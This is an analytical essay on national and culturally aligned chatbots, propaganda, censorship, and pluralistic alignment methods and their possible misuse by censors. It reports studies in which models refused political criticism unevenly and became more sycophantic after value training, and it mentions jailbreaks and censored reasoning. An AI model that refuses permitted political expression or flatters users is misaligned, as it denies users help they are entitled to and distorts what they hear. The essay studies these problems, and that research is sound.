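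Overall, the propaganda lowered people's opinion of their country and government and made them more eager to move abroad. It also reduced their willingness to protest by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang argues that crude propaganda makes people think less of the state, but also makes them think twice before opposing it, because a state that can impose absurd messages on everyone must be powerful. The gala report, the blandest of the three, hardly changed opinions but still reduced willingness to protest.

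*A difficult test for hard propaganda*, an experiment in Venezuela, found a similar split. People who saw crude propaganda were less willing to join protests but more motivated to challenge the government. Yang and Zhu add in *Twisted tongue* that crude and subtle propaganda both have serious limits during crises.

So citizens can behave more alike while their private opinions move away from the official one. This means that an audit of how slanted a chatbot's answers are may not show how much they influence opinion. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) describes a test in which Kimi, a Chinese model, answered a question about Australia's view of the international order with praise for the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. An auditor would rightly rate that answer as severely slanted, but many readers would probably laugh at it. The auditor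 would rate an answer that omits a protest as less slanted, though it might shape opinion more.

### How an assistant differs from a news bulletin

People have less reason to discount the government's line in a chatbot's answer than on television news, because the answer has no visible author. Viewers of China's main evening news know who is behind it, and many ridicule it. But if a woman asks a chatbot about nursing costs and visa rules, and the answer includes a sentence about what a daughter owes her country, she can't tell whether that sentence is the government's line or what most people around her think.

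She has also told the chatbot about her father, so it can apply an official value to her own case. Instead of repeating the slogan "Serve the motherland", it can advise her that "your father's doctors are here, and so are the people who would help you", which can favour the same choice. She probably isn't on her guard, because her question wasn't political. But audits so far have found a slant mainly on politics, so advice like this may still be rare.

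An assistant is weaker than television in other respects. Huang argues that crude propaganda deters dissent partly because everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. Conversations with a chatbot are private, so they don't signal the state's power in the same way. A user can also press for details, and an evasive second answer may make her suspicious of the first.

Experiments on Chinese users bear on these questions but do not settle them. *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts* (2025) cites one in which government chatbots made people more willing to take part in public affairs online, but this is not a change in political belief. In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, 813 people discussed genetically modified food with a chatbot based on DeepSeek, which tailored its arguments to some of them. The same design would work for a political subject, but researchers might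 not be able to carry it out. Chen and Yang had to cut recruitment short at one of two universities because of severe political pressure.

### What citizens leave unsaid

People who live under censorship may hide their opinions, and a model trained on their words would then overstate how much they agree. Suppose 30 of 100 citizens oppose a policy, and half of the opponents keep quiet. Critics would then be 15 of the 85 people who speak, or about 18 per cent. If a chatbot trained on their words tells people that few object, more critics may fall silent. If only a quarter of the 30 opponents still spoke, they would make up about 10 per cent of the voices, even though no one had changed their mind.

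Nobody knows how much citizens hold back from chatbots, but Chen and Yang tested whether the students they surveyed held back. They asked half the students directly whether they distrusted China's central government. The other half saw the same statement in a list and reported only how many statements they agreed with, so nobody could work out an individual's answer. Estimated distrust was 68.9 per cent from the direct question and 69.7 per cent from the list, so the students seem to have answered honestly. However, independent researchers had promised them confidentiality, and users of a commercial chatbot under state supervision have no such promise.

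The same figures are evidence against the idea that controlling information makes everyone think alike. These students had grown up with censored news, yet more than two thirds of them distrusted the central government before the experiment began.

Censors also remove words that people do write. Waight and colleagues describe governments both filling training text with their own material and deleting criticism from it. They also cite work suggesting that developers can't easily remove the influence of particular texts from a trained model without damaging it. This supports the claim that controlled speech reaches models. There is much less evidence that a chatbot's influence on its users then returns to models through their chats, because most of the state media in today's training text was written without any influence from chatbots.

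### Ways round the official chatbot

Many Russians use foreign AI. In the poll that TASS reported, ChatGPT was the most popular system, at 27 per cent, ahead of YandexGPT at 23 and China's DeepSeek at 20. In anonymised data from early 2026 from Beeline, a mobile operator, 67 per cent of AI users used Yandex's Alisa, 29 per cent DeepSeek and 7 per cent ChatGPT, according to www1.ru's *Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* (2026). Habits may have changed between the poll and the Beeline data, but an operator may also fail to recognise ChatGPT traffic that goes through a virtual private network (VPN), which many people use to get round blocks.

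Russians are used to getting around censorship. Meduza's *49% of Russians still read Telegram channels despite blocking, Levada poll finds* (2026) reports that nearly half the population still read channels on Telegram, a messaging app, at least once a week in March 2026, although the authorities had blocked the app almost completely. The contrast with Chen and Yang's students fits Roberts's argument. Russians lost something they already used and valued, whereas most of the students had never read the foreign press.

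Either Russia or foreign providers could restrict Russians' access to foreign chatbots. In March 2026 Russia's Ministry of Digital Development proposed powers to ban or limit foreign AI that sends users' data abroad, according to Mail.ru's *Минцифры предложило ограничить ChatGPT и Gemini*. The proposal would still have allowed Chinese models running on Russian servers. BFM.ru's *Сайт нейросети ChatGPT перестал открываться в России* (2026) reports that ChatGPT stopped opening in Russia for several hours in September, and The Moscow Times' *В России могли начать блокировку ChatGPT* (2026) reports complaints from 27 regions.

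The American companies themselves bar users in Russia and China. A manager at the Russian company MWS AI, quoted by Verpeta (2026) in *В MWS AI допустили полную блокировку россиян в ChatGPT и Claude*, said that the American companies don't always enforce the ban strictly but might once they are listed on the stock exchange. Strict enforcement would leave Russians more dependent on the systems that the Russian government prefers.

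Some foreign chatbots also restrict political expression. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports a test by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. The board asked ten commercial models, from DeepSeek and five American companies, to write political criticism such as protest flyers.

The models refused 34 per cent of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 per cent of those about five freer ones, even though the researchers were in Australia. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a flyer against Xi Jinping and fulfilled every request for one against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none, so whether a dissident gets help can depend on which foreign model they use.

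Censorship in a model's answers is sometimes visible in its written reasoning. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* compared DeepSeek's reasoning with its final answers and found material in the reasoning that the answers left out. Users can read the omitted material if their app displays the reasoning.

Caution about AI in general is also common. In a poll by Sber and the media company Rambler, reported in TASS's *One in four Russians use AI in daily life*, 75 per cent treated AI's recommendations as advice that can be wrong. But Sber sells AI, and people who doubt a chatbot's arithmetic may still trust its account of history.

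### Majority identity in a democracy

A government can present the majority's identity as the nation's without censoring anyone, and India's AI policy is a documented case. In an essay for E-International Relations (2025), Nicholas Morieson describes state programmes that digitise ancient manuscripts and heritage sites, combine AI with traditional Ayurvedic medicine and build tools for India's many languages. He considers India's approach more pluralist than China's, but also designed to align AI with a Hindu civilisational identity.

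The pressure on minorities could be mild in any one answer. A Muslim student in Kerala might ask a school chatbot how Indians mourn a parent and read only about Hindu rites. By leaving out her own customs, the answer implies that they aren't Indian, even though everything in it is true and nobody has forbidden them. Speakers of a language that the national system handles badly have to switch to Hindi or English to get good help, which is the pressure that Kymlicka described.

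Morieson documents the identity in the policy but offers no evidence that Indian chatbots give such answers or that minorities have changed their beliefs. The language tools may well help some minorities. Indians can also use foreign chatbots, criticise the national ones in the press and vote against the government that pays for them. These freedoms make uniformity much less likely than in China, but they protect a minority less well if most voters are happy with the system.

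### Selling aligned systems abroad

Russia wants to sell AI to countries that distrust Western models. Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior executive at the state-controlled bank Sberbank, told Reuters in June 2026 that such a system would at first be slower than its American and Chinese rivals and "not as smart", "but it will align with your values". According to Dagens, the models would take account of "local mentality and traditions". The offer is still mostly a plan. The bank says that a partnership with the United Arab Emirates on its GigaChat model would need serious technological and legal groundwork.

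An importing country might get a model that works in its own language and runs on its own servers, sooner and more cheaply than it could build one. Having another supplier would also strengthen the country's position in negotiations with American and Chinese companies.

The main political risk is that an exported model will repeat the exporter's political positions. CEIAS, an institute for Asian studies in Bratislava, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. The table shows the share of answers on the ten most sensitive topics in which material about China, often official rhetoric, replaced material about the country in question.

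| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

The topic mattered much more than the country's relations with China. Questions about food, geography or education caused no trouble, except when the country was Taiwan. A Kenyan ministry that used Qwen to advise farmers would probably never notice the problem, but one that used Kimi to brief its diplomats soon would. CEIAS asked each question only once in each language, had Claude grade the answers, and reached the models through an intermediary that may have added its own instructions. The figures are therefore approximate, and they don't cover Kiswahili or any other language an importer might use.

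A smaller test by the company NewsGuard supports the same conclusion. According to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026), seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53 per cent of the time. The test used only ten claims, all promoted by Chinese state media or pro-China accounts, so the rate would be much lower for ordinary questions.

No comparable test of an exported Russian model seems to exist. If Sberbank adapted GigaChat for another country, somebody would have to decide what that country's "mentality" is, and the customer would often be a government. Its officials could ask for answers that favour them, as Abu Dhabi reportedly hoped to do with ChatGPT. Citizens who disagreed with their government might then get answers slanted towards it as well as towards Russia.

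## How can a culturally specific system be built without narrowing its users' thinking?

A country can buy or build a culturally specific system that doesn't repeat a single view. Researchers, companies and communities have proposed several safeguards that act on different steps of the feedback loop. Most change either the answers people get or the data that later models learn from.

### One question, three pluralistic answers

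Pluralistic alignment means training a model to represent people's disagreements instead of averaging their views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three versions, all of which act on the answering step. Suppose Germans ask a chatbot whether a child has a duty to care for an ill parent.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers at once. (The Overton window is the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable.) Asked whether children have a duty to care for their parents, it would tell every user that many people think so, that many others would leave care to professionals, and that some think a child should help but not give up her career. A steerable model reasons from whatever perspective the user names, so someone who asks for a Catholic view gets one. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as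 often as the population does. Going by the World Values Survey, about 48 of every 100 Germans who asked the question would be told yes, 36 no and 15 neither.

The distributional version works much better for survey research than for advice. The hundred answers together represent Germany, but each person asking for advice gets only one of them, more or less at random.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how close eight models came to the Overton version. They had 1,208 Americans write their own views on three of 60 questions, vote on one another's statements, and rate how well each model's answer represented them. The researchers grouped people who voted alike, and counted a group's view as covered if its members gave the answer an average of at least 4 out of 5. Then

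coverage = number of views covered / number of views found.

Researchers found six views on gun control among the participants. An answer covering two of these views would score 0.33, even if two thirds of the participants held those two. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, while covering one view per question would average 0.169. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

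*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana et al., 2026) also found that models present fewer of the views people hold once the user reveals her own. A woman who begins "I know I should stay with my father, but" would therefore tend to see a narrower range of views than one who asks the same question without stating her view.

A long list of considerations can also look more complete than it is. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares book reviews written by several language models with human ones. Gemini 2.5, writing as a series of personas, touched on 98 per cent of the topics that human reviewers discussed, but all the models covered a much smaller share of the reviewers' perspectives on those topics.

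Developers can produce Overton answers by merging the outputs of several community-specific models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to present many perspectives, which would suit a country with little money. Overton pluralism is the most promising form of pluralism for a national chatbot, but *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviewed 70 works and found none that met its criteria for testing Overton pluralism against the views of a particular country or of groups within one.

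Research on steering is further along, and it suggests starting from individuals instead of nationalities. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used the Schwartz questionnaires of 152 Americans and a set of 1,501 invented dilemmas. For each of the 19 values, they calculated

score = importance to this person × relevance to this question,

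where importance is relative to the person's own average and relevance is 0, 0.5 or 1. They then told the model to respect the two values with the highest scores. Suppose the woman scores 1.2 for caring, 0.4 for achievement and −0.6 for tradition, and all three are fully relevant to her question. The model would emphasise caring and achievement, and give tradition less weight.

Answers built this way matched people's priorities better than answers based on their age, gender, politics and ethnicity, and better than answers based on the whole questionnaire. This is a good reason for a national chatbot to ask users what they value instead of assuming it from their nationality. But advice built around a user's top two values will seldom remind them of their other values, so it could harden their priorities even if it never flatters them.

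Training a model to match a population's spread of views can work, at least on a small scale. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on the full range of Americans' answers to opinion polls. On questions the model hadn't seen, training reduced the average distance between its answers and the public's from 0.22 to 0.13. A version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability, so the side effects are hard to predict.

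Zhang and colleagues trained models on individual respondents' answers and got much less variety. On a count of how many different options appeared in the answers, people scored 3.61, the original models a little over 2, and the trained models close to 1. The contrast suggests that developers should train on the whole spread of answers, although the two experiments used different models and measures.

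A model can match the national figures perfectly and still make large errors about groups within the country. A hypothetical example from Wu and Bodhwani can be applied to the duty of care. Suppose 80 per cent of older people and 20 per cent of younger people say that children owe their parents care, and the two groups are equally large. A model that swaps the two groups' figures would still give the correct national figure of 50 per cent, while misrepresenting most people in both groups.

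### Does pluralism make a model less safe?

A developer might worry that including everyone's views means including those of people who tolerate abuse. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI answers to prompts about gender. They then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, using different methods to handle disagreement among raters.

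| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Only answers that all raters agreed on | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than a majority vote did. Using only unanimous answers did poorly, partly because raters disagreed about roughly 85 per cent of the answers, which left little data. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it combines conflicting ratings into one number, so the benefit seems to come mainly from not discarding minority ratings.

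Models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than those trained on men's, so steering a model towards one group can change its safety as well as the opinions it expresses.

Training a model to express particular values has a different drawback. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, trained eight open models towards each of 15 values, from empathy to deception. Positive values made the models safer, although in some earlier experiments, models trained towards particular values had behaved more harmfully. But all 15 values made the models more validating and sycophantic. A ministry that trains a chatbot to be compassionate could also make it agree with users too readily.

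Cultural training can also improve ordinary measures of quality. *AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports that culturally trained models scored 4 to 6 per cent higher on a combined measure of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and made 18 per cent fewer cultural mistakes. A developer would still need to check variety separately.

### What a supplier won't change

Countries that adapt a foreign model depend on what the supplier allows. OpenAI's rules of February 2026 prohibit every deployment, including those for governments, from enabling persecution or mass surveillance, manipulating people, or eroding their participation in civic life.

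OpenAI promises more for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localisation can change the language and tone of an answer, but not the substance or balance of facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, it has to tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. It also has to identify anything added.

Suppose a country bans criticism of its officials, and a user there asks why a minister resigned. ChatGPT could leave out the corruption allegations, but would have to tell the user that it had omitted allegations because of the law. Albergotti reports a similar plan for the global ChatGPT in the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI intends to tell users when legal restrictions apply to their questions.

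Such a notice could do a lot to keep users' views from narrowing, because Roberts's research suggests that people who notice censorship are more likely to look for a way round it. A government might ban the notice too, for the same reason. OpenAI would then have to break its promise, break the law or withdraw the product.

The chatbot for the UAE's own government is a harder case because it isn't a consumer product, so the promises about facts and omissions may not cover it. If it repeated the monarchy's political line to civil servants, only the red lines would clearly apply, and OpenAI would decide whether that amounts to manipulation. It would be even less clear which rules apply if the government later used the same system to answer citizens.

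Even for consumers, a rule about facts does little to prevent a slant in values, and OpenAI wants localisation to reflect local norms and values. A chatbot could get every fact about visas and nursing right, yet always discuss the father first and call the job "tempting". To check the factual promise, researchers could ask local and global versions the same questions and compare what each leaves out, but they would need a separate test for emphasis.

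### Community ownership

Mukherjee and Mathew want communities to own the means of shaping AI, and borrow the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) that First Nations in Canada established for information about themselves. Under these principles, a Cree community that recorded its elders' stories would own the recordings collectively, decide who may use them and for what, have access to information that others hold about the community, and keep the files on machines it controls.

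This gives the community a say in both a model's initial training data and the user conversations that feed back into later training. The community could, for instance, license the recordings for a health chatbot but refuse to let the developer train later models on its members' conversations.

Communities could also control the standards a model is trained to follow. Mukherjee and Mathew favour Constitutional AI, a method from the American company Anthropic in which a model criticises and revises its own drafts according to written principles. A second model then scores answers by the same principles, and the developer uses the scores in training. Native speakers would write the principles and the test questions. If a chatbot let a caste slur through, testers could check whether it had failed to recognise the word or had recognised it but reproduced patterns from its earlier training.

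Mukherjee and Mathew present an argument rather than results, and they openly acknowledge the difficulties. Communities struggle to agree on what a model should reward, and their norms change. Letting a trained model consult local documents is cheap but doesn't override the model's defaults. Public consultations can feel tokenistic.

Possession is also hard to enforce once a developer has trained a model on a copy of a text, because the text's influence is difficult to remove. Whoever controls the archive decides whose stories represent the community, so internal minorities need protection from the community's leaders as well as from foreign companies. Local control doesn't by itself weaken the feedback loop, since a community that heavily trusts its own chatbot could still cross the lock-in threshold.

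### Interrupting the loop

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) traces the problem to single conversations, where users give high ratings to answers that agree with them, and those ratings then help train the next model. One remedy is to give less weight to ratings from people the chatbot has already influenced.

Suppose 100 people choose between an answer that favours staying with an ill parent and one that favours leaving. Fifty of them have discussed such cases with the chatbot before, and 45 of those choose "stay". Of the 50 who haven't, 35 do. A simple count gives 80 per cent for staying. If the developer gives each rating from the first group a fifth of the normal weight, the result is

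(0.2 × 45 + 35) / (0.2 × 50 + 50) = 44 / 60 ≈ 73 per cent.

The correction depends on knowing which users the chatbot has influenced, and developers usually know little about this. Influenced users may also have differed from the others from the start. If devout people are more likely to ask a chatbot about family duty, discounting their ratings makes the next model less representative. A developer could estimate the chatbot's influence more fairly by having it take no side on family questions for a random group of users, then comparing their later ratings with everyone else's.

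Developers can also act on the influence step by making sure that people meet opposing views. Mundada and colleagues' result suggests a simple way to do this. The developer could have the model draft a range of views before it sees the user's opinion, and add the personal details afterwards.

Users may not welcome a system that avoids narrowing their thinking, since many prefer a chatbot that agrees with them and some resist one that doesn't. When users do change their minds, a developer could compare those changes with the ones seen in deliberative polls, as DeliberationBench does.

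Sorensen and colleagues also warn of false balance, in which an answer gives a fringe view as much room as a common one. They suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, though models do this poorly. On questions of values, stating a view's support could itself narrow users' thinking somewhat, because telling the woman "most people here think you should stay" puts pressure on her even when it is accurate.

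Judging any of these measures requires tracking variety over time, both in the model's answers and among its users. *POW* (2025) maps the range of political positions that models are willing to express. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash covered 67 per cent of the map, while DeepSeek-R1 covered only 1 per cent. Newer models from most companies leaned further left and more liberal by default, but they were also willing to express a wider range of positions, which an audit of defaults alone would have missed.

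Neutrality is a poor substitute for either measurement. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with better coverage tended to be the ones that people in another study had judged more slanted, perhaps because a bland middle answer leaves many people out even though it offends few. They could compare only seven models, so the pattern may be due to chance. But a regulator who rewarded only neutrality might get less variety.

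Measuring users' views is slower and costs more than measuring the model's outputs. Researchers would have to survey the same random sample of citizens every year, including people who don't use the chatbot, and report the spread of views within each group as well as the averages. If views became less varied, the developer would know where to look for possible harm, but the change wouldn't prove that the chatbot had done any, since people may agree more because they have learned something.

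### The freedom to leave

All these safeguards depend on whoever runs the system, so users also need access to other systems. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) compares AI models with newspapers, because no single one can be completely neutral but a variety of them can give readers a more balanced picture.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a view as covered if any of the eight models represented it well. Coverage by this measure was 0.687, far above any single model's score, which suggests that a variety of models helps. But almost a third of the views were still missing, and hardly anyone asks eight chatbots the same question.

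Users have a real choice only if the alternatives work in their language and they can leave without losing access to a school or clinic that has adopted the national system. They should also be able to take their saved conversations with them. Even then, many people won't look elsewhere, as Chen and Yang found with students in Beijing. Competition also does little to weaken the feedback loop if the rival models learn from the same people.

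### Building tools for censors

Ball and Hackemann mainly argue that alignment methods are dual-use. The techniques that make a model follow a set of values work for any set, so whoever chooses the values determines whether the result protects people or silences them. They count it as misuse to use these methods to violate internationally recognised human rights, or to serve a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision.

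Every stage of development has the potential to narrow users' thinking. Filtering the pretraining text takes a lot of resources, but it keeps knowledge out of the model from the start. Post-training takes fewer resources, and its effects persist. Hidden instructions and output filters take few resources and are quick to change, but they don't change the underlying model.

Ball and Hackemann cite reports that China's regulator requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Developers elsewhere use the same kinds of questions and prompts to stop models from explaining how to build bombs.

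The objection applies to the proposals for protecting diversity too.

| Method | Intended use | A censor's use |
|---|---|---|
| Overton answers | Present every reasonable view | Decide which views are reasonable |
| Steering | Let the user pick a perspective | Pick it for her, out of sight |
| Matching a population | Reflect the spread of opinion | Use a survey that people were afraid to answer honestly |
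| Community-written principles | Let native speakers set standards | Have a ministry write them in the community's name |
| Discounting influenced ratings | Remove the model's own echo | Remove citizens who read foreign news |
| Measuring diversity | Detect narrowing | Find out where dissent is growing |

Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, because poorly aligned systems already harm people and more autonomous ones could do much greater damage. They recommend giving independent auditors access to training methods and data, and developing tests that don't require AI companies' cooperation. These tests should cover politics worldwide, and authoritarian leanings as well as left and right. The two also call for competition between models and public education, and want researchers to discuss misuse more honestly in their papers.

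Better cultural methods can make censorship harder to notice than a ban, which remains a concern even though censors don't need these methods. A government can ban a foreign chatbot, as China has done, and China was censoring its own chatbots without using pluralistic alignment. Abandoning cultural methods would therefore leave Chinese censorship in place and give Kiswahili speakers worse tools.

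Ball and Hackemann partly accept another reply, that courts and laws prevent this kind of abuse in democracies, but note that this requires a state willing and able to enforce the law, including on foreign models. They also consider the libertarian view that alignment itself is paternalistic and that jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) are a safeguard for people under repressive governments. They don't adopt this view because the same prompts help criminals.

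A better answer to the objection is to look at who controls the system's perspective. A setting that lets the woman choose a Catholic perspective may use the same technique as a hidden instruction that imposes it on her, but she can see and change the setting. Published principles, notices of omissions and the ability to switch systems therefore matter more than the developer's choice of training method. A government that wants to censor can refuse all three, though refusing would be a warning to foreign buyers of its models.

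The recommendations are weakest where the state is the censor, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. Outsiders can still test the models, as Pan and Xu did, but citizens may never see the results. Albergotti expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media, because open models are becoming small enough to run on a phone and dissidents can share them. People would still need a reason to install these models.
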